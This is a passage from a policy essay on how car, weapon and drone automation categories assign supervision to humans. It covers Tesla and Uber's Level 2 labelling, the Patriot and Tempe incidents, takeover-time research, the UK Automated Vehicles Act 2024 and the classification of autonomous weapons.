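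In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled consumers. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

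The recall came more than two years after the investigation opened, the verdict six years after the crash, and the marketing decision six years after the consumer groups' complaint. Under a permit, the DMV would have received crash and disengagement reports earlier, while the beta was still small.

### Drive Pilot and the attraction of Level 2+

Mercedes-Benz took on more obligations by labelling its Drive Pilot system Level 3 rather than Level 2. The system let the driver read or watch a film in slow motorway traffic. Germany approved it under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021, and Nevada and California cleared it in 2023. Mercedes had to meet the UN requirements for takeovers and safe stops, and it said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving.

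Mercedes's Drive Pilot initially worked only up to 60 km/h in Germany and 40 mph in the United States, on approved motorways in good conditions. American customers paid $2,500 a year for it. Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h. Few people bought the system, and in early 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, and turned to a supervised system that drives on city streets as well as motorways.

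The industry calls such products "Level 2+" or, when they handle city streets, "Level 2++", though SAE recognises neither term. Companies use the labels to tell buyers that the car does much more than keep its lane, but the driver keeps the legal duties of Level 2. According to S&P Global Mobility, the industry has adopted Level 2+ "as a destination in itself". Many makers avoid Level 3 because the standard leaves it unclear when and how the system must hand over to the driver in an emergency. Chinese companies are rapidly extending the uses of Level 2+.

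A maker can choose a supervised label in good faith, since it is the accurate one for a car that can't reliably tell when it needs help. But a very capable supervised system may be harder to supervise than a crude one, and Koopman regards this as the main danger.

*Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2024) proposed an official Level 2+ category for Level 2 features that can also turn at an intersection or take a motorway exit. Lawmakers would regulate these features together with Level 3. Regulators would then classify a feature by what it can do, which an inspector could check quickly, instead of by design intent. The rule would also cover makers whose supervised products are honestly labelled and well monitored. Koopman accepts that because, on this view, the risk comes from asking an ordinary driver to watch a car that almost never makes mistakes.

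### Honest classification and gaming

When design intent decides the level, a company is honest in using a low label if the label describes the product it is trying to make. A carmaker uses Level 2 as SAE intended if it builds a motorway assistant, tells buyers to watch the road, checks that they do and has no plan to let them look away. It faces lighter legal requirements because the product is limited.

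Uber's use of the Level 2 label in 2016 was almost entirely an attempt to game the permit rules. The company was developing self-driving cars and advertised them as such. It cited their temporary need for a human monitor only when the state asked it to get a permit. Accepting the autonomous label would not have changed the cars or the test programme.

Tesla's use of the label is harder to judge. Its engineers' account of what the software could do in 2020 was candid, and a driver who believed Tesla's letters to the DMV would have used the car more safely than one who believed its marketing. But Tesla was also collecting data from customers' cars to improve the software, and selling customers the prospect of a car that needed no driver. Regulators had good grounds to accept Level 2 if they considered only the current release, but also to demand a permit if they considered the development programme.

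Later events support the second view of what Tesla intended. In June 2025, Tesla began selling rides in Austin in Model Y cars running a version of FSD, with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the front passenger seat. It started removing those employees in January 2026, and the Cybercab, which Tesla declares to be Level 4, joined the Austin service that September. These events make the distinction in Tesla's letters look weaker, though they don't prove that the 2020 beta was an earlier stage of the same feature.

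Tesla kept the Level 2 label where a person remained at the wheel, and owners still use FSD (Supervised) at that level. When Tesla launched a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, it put an employee in the driver's seat and ran the service as ordinary chauffeured transport. As in Uber's Volvos, passengers rode through San Francisco in cars that steered themselves while an employee supervised. Unlike Uber, Tesla could point out that it was already selling the supervised software to the public as a finished Level 2 product.

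## Whether people can do the supervising the categories assign them

Car, weapon and drone rules each include a category that is lawful because a person is watching. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, an operator has to oversee a ship's gun in automatic mode, and a remote pilot has to be ready to redirect a drone. Accident investigators and psychologists have found that how well people do these jobs depends mainly on what they have to notice and how much time they have to act.

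### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist, warned in 1992 against relying on this mode lower in the atmosphere, where the computer was more likely to misidentify objects.

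During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's electronic identification system had probably lost power without alerting its crew, so it did not reply to the battery's query.

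The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, followed their rules of engagement and fired, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A human crew made the decision but had little information to help them catch the computer's mistake.

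*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The British inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable, unless the two figures measure different parts of the engagement.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then caused a Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The new safeguard depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

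A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reported that Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and succeeded at least eight times. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Two mistaken shots amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriots. When real targets are this rare, a computer can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

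The task force recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at staying vigilant when almost nothing happens. An automated system run by "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system", Hawley writes. The Pentagon's operator-supervised class depends on whether a weapon's design lets an operator stop an engagement. The Patriot's design allowed this, so a weapon can meet the definition even if its crew is unlikely to intervene in time.

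In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer. But friendly-fire errors recurred during a 2006 test of upgraded software, and in 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

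### One operator, several drones

Military researchers have also tested how many vehicles one person can supervise. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

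Robotics researchers estimate an operator's capacity with a simple formula:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can run unattended ÷ time the operator spends on it) + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help, one person could in theory handle ten. But a drone may have to wait because the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added this waiting time to the time the operator spends on each vehicle. In this invented example, two minutes of waiting lowers the estimate from ten drones to four.

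In simulations, including waiting time cut estimated operator capacity by up to 67%. Capacity fell by 36% even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected. The delays came mainly from operators losing track of what was happening.

Better autopilots let drones fly unattended for longer, but they don't ensure that an operator notices when one is in trouble. Averages also hide the worst moments, such as when a storm causes problems for every drone at once. These experiments used simulated military missions, so their numbers don't translate directly into limits for delivery companies. The FAA has to deal with the same supervision problem in its Part 108 staffing limits.

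### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber safety driver, was at the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

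| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and, by design, holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
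| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash, so the supervision Uber relied on was physically possible. But Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

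About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But she later missed a danger that the system had not warned her about.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

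Arizona had also relied on the safety driver. Under a governor's order issued that month, only companies testing cars with no one inside had to confirm in writing that they met certain conditions.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a second employee. They also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on another phone.

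### How quickly drivers take over

A Level 3 driver has an easier task than Vasquez had, because the system is supposed to request a takeover. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a request or a hazard. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

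Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. They were also slower when they had more time, so a slow response doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have acted sooner. Only five of the studies used a real car.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. They divide this period into two parts:

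time available = time to take over + buffer for completing the manoeuvre

In the studies compared, the first part averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers nearly 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise some problems from a long way off. A much earlier warning isn't necessarily better, because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

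Averages can make a time limit look safer than it is. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower than that average would need about eight seconds, longer than the seven that many studies allow. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver may brake within two seconds without understanding what is happening.

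The 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took drivers 1.14 seconds on average. The drivers were probably that fast largely because they were test drivers already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

### Attention and crashes at Level 2

Reagan and colleagues (2021), from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied what drivers do when a car steers itself but they still have to watch. They followed 20 drivers for a month, ten of whom had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. By the end, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate for all drivers, but the change is what one would expect if drivers come to trust a system that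 seldom fails.

Crash records show no clear safety benefit from partial automation. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) compared crash rates for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs with and without partial automation. BMWs that had it did not crash significantly less often than those with only lane departure prevention. Nissans with partial automation (ProPILOT Assist) had fewer crashes on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have used it. Some other difference between the cars or their owners may therefore explain the lower rate.

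Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and ProPILOT, Nissan's partial automation system, added no further benefit, according to CleanTechnica (2024). The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared partial automation to heated seats, calling it a convenience rather than a safety technology (IIHS, 2024). These results weaken the argument that a computer and a supervising driver are safer together than a driver with ordinary crash-prevention technology, though they don't show that partial automation causes more crashes.

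### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

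The F/A-18 case fits this description well. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready" for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In the Tempe crash, Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them, and watching the road was her main job. Her conviction therefore doesn't show that the law punished someone for failing at an impossible task. But Uber had designed her job in a way that made a lapse likely and had removed safeguards that might have made a lapse harmless, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

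In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight they require. Green argued that the requirement can then make a flawed system seem acceptable and let its makers and the agencies that use it avoid responsibility. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public then review the decision.

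Green was writing about government decisions such as bail and benefits, where an official usually has longer to think than a driver does. An imperfect supervisor is better than none if the supervisor is an extra safeguard, but in Tempe, Uber relied on the supervisor instead of emergency braking.

### What makes supervision work better

Companies can also monitor the people who supervise the machines. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and installed a camera system that sent an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems.

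Carmakers have done less for ordinary drivers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* rated the safeguards on only one partial automation system, the Lexus LS's Teammate, as acceptable. It rated two others marginal and the rest poor. Monitoring also has limits, because a camera can detect that a driver is facing the road but not whether the driver has understood what is ahead. Tesla's 2023 recall added attention checks, but updated cars still crashed.

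Training helps most when it includes situations in which the automation is wrong. Hawley criticises the Army for teaching Patriot crews set drills and moving people to other jobs before they became expert. Air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers can stay reliable in complex and unpredictable conditions, but their staff work in teams and train for years, which a carmaker can't expect of everyone who buys a car.

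Restricting where a system operates can also make the supervisor's job easier. Hawley accepts automatic fire against a mass missile attack because such an attack would overwhelm human operators. Automatic fire is much more dangerous in airspace full of friendly aircraft, even when the crew watches closely.

### Which roles people can fill

| Role | Who has it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
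| Approving a single action | Operator of a semi-autonomous weapon | Plausible if the operator has time and information from outside the system |
| Taking over after a clear alarm | Level 3 driver | Realistic for most drivers given around ten seconds, if the car can stop safely when someone doesn't respond |
| Noticing a failure without an alarm | Level 2 driver, safety driver, supervisor of an automatic weapon | Unreliable over long periods, especially for one person working alone |
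| Helping any of several vehicles | Remote pilot of several drones | Realistic for a small number, depending on how many may need help at once |

The evidence is weakest for the approval role, because the Patriot cases show how approval fails but not how often it succeeds. The evidence for cars is stronger, and it conflicts with how the law treats the levels. Level 2 gives the driver the harder supervisory job, yet California requires a permit for Level 3 but not for Level 2. A company can therefore avoid the permit by offering a Level 2 system, which gives its customers the task that people do worse.

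## Vehicle laws that moved away from levels, 2018 to 2026

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on changes to the law, reviewed automated driving from 2018 to 2022. They looked for a scheme that would depend less on the label a company gives its own product. They received 404 written responses over three consultations and published a joint report in January 2022. Parliament based the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on their scheme, and the Act's test for self-driving does not use SAE levels.

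### Why the Law Commissions rejected levels

The Commissions borrowed much of SAE's vocabulary, including the dynamic driving task and the operational design domain, but attached no legal duty to a level. An authority that lets drivers look away must verify what the car can do, but a level reflects only what its designer intends. The Commissions also found that even people working in the field understood the levels differently. Many relied on SAE's summary chart instead of the full 41-page standard.

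The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 was especially unclear. It is supposed to depend on what happens when a driver ignores a request to take over. A Level 4 system then brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, while a Level 3 system relies on the person. But SAE accepts a stop in the car's own lane as a minimal risk condition, and it describes an emergency stop after the driving system has failed in nearly the same way, though it does not count that stop as part of the fallback. Some Level 3 systems can also reach a minimal risk condition in limited circumstances. Two cars stopped in their lanes with their hazard lights flashing could therefore be at different levels.

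The Commissions also thought Level 3 gave drivers an unrealistic task. SAE expects someone who isn't watching the road to notice a burst tyre and steer to the hard shoulder. Even attentive drivers often handle this badly, and US incidents involving tyre blow-outs killed 612 people in 2019. Germany requires drivers to take over in "obvious circumstances", and France expects them to make way for emergency vehicles. The Commissions feared that lawmakers would base lists of such duties on what the system could not do, rather than on what an inattentive person could notice. A company could then blame the person for a failure of its system.

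They recommended that the person should only have to respond to a clear and timely demand to take over. SAE illustrates the difference between monitoring a system and noticing an alert with a fire alarm, which people can hear without having monitored it. This test is stricter than Level 3 because the person never has to spot a failure unprompted, but looser than Level 4 because a company may rely on the person's response to the demand in its safety case.

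The Commissions initially proposed that a vehicle could count as self-driving even if someone monitored it remotely on a screen. A sizeable minority of respondents objected that the same monitoring would disqualify a vehicle if the person sat inside it. In their final report, the Commissions applied the same test to remote and in-vehicle monitoring.

### How the Automated Vehicles Act works

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the **self-driving test** if it is designed to "travel autonomously" using one of its features and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The result depends on location and circumstances, so a car may pass on a dry motorway and fail in a town centre.

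The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes. Each authorisation must name the feature, where and in what circumstances it can drive, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a person who can take over. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes two official examples, a motorway chauffeur system that needs such a person and a self-driving airport shuttle that does not. The Secretary of State can suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspected problem, and a single traffic infraction by the vehicle is enough to justify action.

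Every authorised vehicle must have an **authorised self-driving entity**, normally the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for keeping the vehicle to the test's standard. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, regulators take the matter up with this company instead of prosecuting the person in the driving seat.

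That person is the **user-in-charge**, who has immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives. A user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, whether or not the person has taken over. The car's authorisation requires it to deal safely with a lack of response, and if it fails to do so, the person keeps the immunity for what that failure causes. Someone who tampers with the car to use the feature outside its authorised conditions loses the immunity.

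Parliament set no minimum number of seconds for taking over, but the period must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely throughout. The Commissions regarded the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 as a minimum for motorway lane-keeping systems. A person who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the car's record of when the feature was on could decide a case.

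Some features don't need anyone on board who can drive. On these **no-user-in-charge** journeys, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. Its staff may answer the vehicle's requests for help, but if they have to watch constantly and be ready to brake, the vehicle doesn't count as driving itself. It is an offence to use a vehicle on a public road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the vehicle. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

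The Act also creates two marketing offences, which developed from the Commissions' proposals. Businesses may not use terms that ministers have reserved for authorised vehicles to promote other vehicles. They also may not tell customers anything likely to confuse them about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself without monitoring, even if the business avoids the reserved terms.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

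Most of the scheme was not yet in force in December 2026. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, so no car in Britain can have an authorised feature yet, and no driver can have the immunity. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) opened a consultation on a draft in June and planned to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

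The draft requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government saw no need for a separate principle on driving without human monitoring, presumably because the Act's definition already covers it.

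The part of the Act covering permits for passenger services came first, taking effect on 15 May 2026 apart from a few provisions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Companies can apply to run services with or without a safety driver. Services in London also need consent from Transport for London, the local transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urged Transport for London to examine road danger, congestion and access for disabled passengers before consenting. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London.

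By early September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. Uber and the British company Wayve had just begun carrying paying passengers there in 15 self-driving cars under ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the driving seat who is legally responsible for the whole journey, however well the software performs. Uber's service also had a supervising driver at the time of its dispute with California nearly ten years earlier, but it lacked the licences it needed.

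### A motorway system sold as driver assistance

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in Britain that can steer, brake and change lanes on motorways, and calls the system driver assistance. The table assumes that the whole Act is in force.

| What the company or owner does | Likely result under the Act |
|---|---|
| Tells drivers to watch the road at all times | Lawful without authorisation, and the driver remains responsible |
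| Suggests in advertisements that drivers can relax and read | Marketing offence if this is likely to confuse customers |
| Declares the system Level 3 and lets drivers look away | No immunity for drivers unless the minister authorises the feature |
| Sends the car out empty | Offence, whatever the company calls the system |
| Has staff watch by video, ready to brake | Does not count as self-driving |
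| Gets authorisation, but tells drivers to look out for ambulances | Driver keeps the immunity if the car fails to give way |

The Act stops Tesla from selling a supervised system by promising an unsupervised one. Tesla also can't give its customers a driver's immunity by choosing a higher level for its own product. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reported in November that the company had already renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

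However, the company does not have to apply for authorisation, even if its car could pass the test. It can tell drivers to keep watching, improve the software with data from their cars, and leave them responsible for crashes. The Act therefore leaves much of the Level 2 loophole open. The Commissions hoped that the right to let customers look away would give companies a clear commercial reason to build cars that are safe without monitoring. The weak sales of Mercedes's Drive Pilot suggest that this right may not be worth much while it applies only to slow traffic on certain motorways.

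A company that does seek authorisation may be able to exploit the phrase "immediate intervention" by describing its remote staff as assistants who answer occasional questions, when in practice the cars depend on them to prevent crashes. Officials would need records of how often and how quickly staff intervened to check the company's description.

### Regulating the supervised car as well

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that the British Act does not: "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. To get approval, a manufacturer has to show that the system checks whether the driver is engaged, gives increasingly urgent warnings if not, and responds safely if the driver still does nothing. The manufacturer also has to monitor how the system performs on the road and report safety problems. UN officials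 describe these systems as Level 2, but the approval requirements concern what the system does and how it keeps the driver involved. Salisbury linked Tesla's hopes of wider approval in the EU and Britain to a further set of amendments, Series 02.

China has also tightened its rules for supervised cars. In April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving", and not to use customers' cars to test new versions of the software without approval. Such a rule would have restricted Tesla's 2020 beta whether or not officials accepted its Level 2 label.

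The ministry kept using levels in its permits. In December 2025 it approved China's first two Level 3 models, one from Changan for congested traffic at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for speeds up to 80 km/h in Beijing. The permits covered specified roads, and designated companies, not private buyers, were to operate the cars. The level in each permit identifies the kind of system, and the conditions on speed, place and operator limit the risk.

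In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. Under the draft, authorities would examine the manufacturer's safety case and safety management, test the vehicle, and review reports from the road. The draft follows SAE's definition of an automated driving system and so keeps the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, but it does not set separate requirements for Levels 3, 4 and 5.

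Bills in the US Congress take a similar approach. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare safety cases for automated driving systems. It would also raise the number of vehicles a manufacturer can exempt from federal safety standards from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. The Stay in Your Lane Act, a Senate bill, would require manufacturers to define where their systems are designed to operate and keep them within those limits, which would make each company's own definition legally binding.

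Other national laws refer to levels more directly. The Commissions noted that France, for example, defines its "partially automated vehicles" in terms of SAE Level 3. France also requires users of these vehicles to make way for emergency vehicles, a duty the British reformers rejected.

### Asking what the person has to do

"If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving", Bryant Walker Smith writes in *Driving Automation Definitions*, even if the car is steering and braking. Smith keeps SAE's levels but explains them through the kinds of trip a person might take. On some trips, the person may have to drive when prompted, and sleeping through the prompt may lead to a crash. On others, the person may have to drive when prompted only in order to reach the destination, and if they sleep through the prompt, the car may stop at the side of the road.

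Smith's question works well as advice to drivers, but a court would have to decide whose expectation counts. A carmaker may tell drivers in the manual to watch the road while suggesting the opposite in its advertising. Under the British Act, officials settle the question by authorising the car before it goes on sale, and drivers of every other car have to assume they are still driving.

Philip Koopman proposed replacing the levels with four operating modes, named for the relationship between the person and the car:

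- **Assistive:** the person drives, and the car helps.
- **Supervised:** the car normally steers and controls its speed, while the person watches the road and is responsible for safety.
- **Automated:** the car drives without anyone watching the road, although a person may still have other duties.
- **Autonomous:** the car operates without needing a person at all.

Koopman's modes give supervision its own category, so a legislature could require attention monitoring, road restrictions or crash reports for every supervised car without first deciding whether its maker intends to build something more advanced. A company could still misclassify an automated car as supervised, but it would gain less by doing so if supervised cars also came with substantial duties.

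### Whether the new laws draw the same line

The main objection to these schemes is that they keep the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 under other names. The British self-driving test, Smith's question and Koopman's modes all separate cars that a person must watch from cars that no one has to watch.

The Commissions accepted that the technology is a continuum and that a very good assistance system may look like a self-driving one. They argued that the law still needs a sharp line, because it is unfair to punish people for missing a hazard after telling them they may look away. Without one, drivers would find out only after a crash whether they should have been watching.

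The new laws change how a car qualifies as self-driving. To have a car authorised in Britain, a company must satisfy an official that the car can drive safely without monitoring, and the company remains answerable for the car's driving afterwards. The minister can withdraw the authorisation if the car stops meeting the standard, whereas an SAE level involves no such official check.

The objection is stronger for companies that would rather have their systems classed as driver assistance. The British Act places no new requirement on them to prove that their customers can supervise the car, although it punishes misleading claims. Regulation 171 does require this proof, so a manufacturer in a country that applies it needs approval for a supervised system too. Calling the motorway system driver assistance would still leave the driver responsible, but the manufacturer could no longer avoid having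 the system examined.

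## Weapon categories in war and diplomacy, 2020 to 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, whereas a car's legal status in Britain will depend on whether anyone has to watch it drive. Since 2020 armies have used several weapons that are hard to classify under the directive. It doesn't bind Libya, Ukraine or Russia, but applying its definitions to their weapons shows which facts an investigator would need.

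### Three weapons and the evidence about them

| Weapon | Little disputed | Alleged or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone | Libyan government forces used it in the country's second civil war | Whether it found and attacked convoys and retreating fighters by itself |
| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | They struck airfields deep inside Russia, and operators chose the target groups | How much the drones decided after losing contact |
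| V2U, a Russian loitering munition | Russia has used it against Ukraine since February 2025 | Whether it selects and attacks targets with no operator involved |

A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the Kargu-2 drone's use in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, according to Noah Tan in Just Security. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

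Neither account establishes whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the directive. A drone might attack without a data link because its operator chose a truck and the link then failed, or because its operator sent it to look for trucks. It would be an autonomous weapon only in the second case. STM describes how crews should use the Kargu-2, but that can't establish how a particular crew in Libya used it.

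In Operation Spiderweb, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Tan, each drone could then adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. Under the directive, a drone that keeps flying towards an aircraft its operator marked is semi-autonomous. It would probably still be semi-autonomous if it chose one bomber from a row its operator had approved, since the directive allows an operator to select a specific group of targets. It would become autonomous if it attacked aircraft that nobody had selected.

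The claims about the V2U come largely from Ukrainian intelligence, which has good reason to study Russian drones but belongs to a party to the war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. The paper's standard, which expects an autonomous drone to plan its route, navigate without GPS, find its target and choose how to strike, may explain part of the inconsistency. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets, which the Israeli Harpy could do in the 1990s. The V2U could therefore fall short of the CSIS standard and still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

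Jamming gives armies a practical reason to make weapons more autonomous. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link, and losing it can make them crash or drift off course. Software that completes an attack on a chosen target solves part of this problem. If the software also finds the target, it solves more of the problem, and the weapon becomes autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

### One drone in several classes

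The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", but according to Tan, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision whenever the drone finds a possible target. The autonomy category of such a drone depends on how a military chooses to operate it.

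| How the drone operates | Class under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| It proposes a target and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous |
| It selects and attacks targets unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| It selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene | Autonomous |

The airframe, sensors and warhead could be identical in all three rows, and the difference may be only a software setting or an order to the crew. An inspector can test whether the software lets the weapon attack without approval. An order is much harder to verify, and a commander who is losing drones to jamming could change it within minutes.

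Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the decision to let it act alone. This test works well for judging an attack afterwards, when investigators can ask what the crew did, but less well for the Pentagon's review, because officials have to classify a weapon before anyone has used it in battle. They can only ask how the military intends to use it, and Tan warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

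### When an approved formation scatters

Even an operator's clear approval may not settle who selected the target. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. Because the formation is a "specific target group", the swarm is semi-autonomous at launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover.

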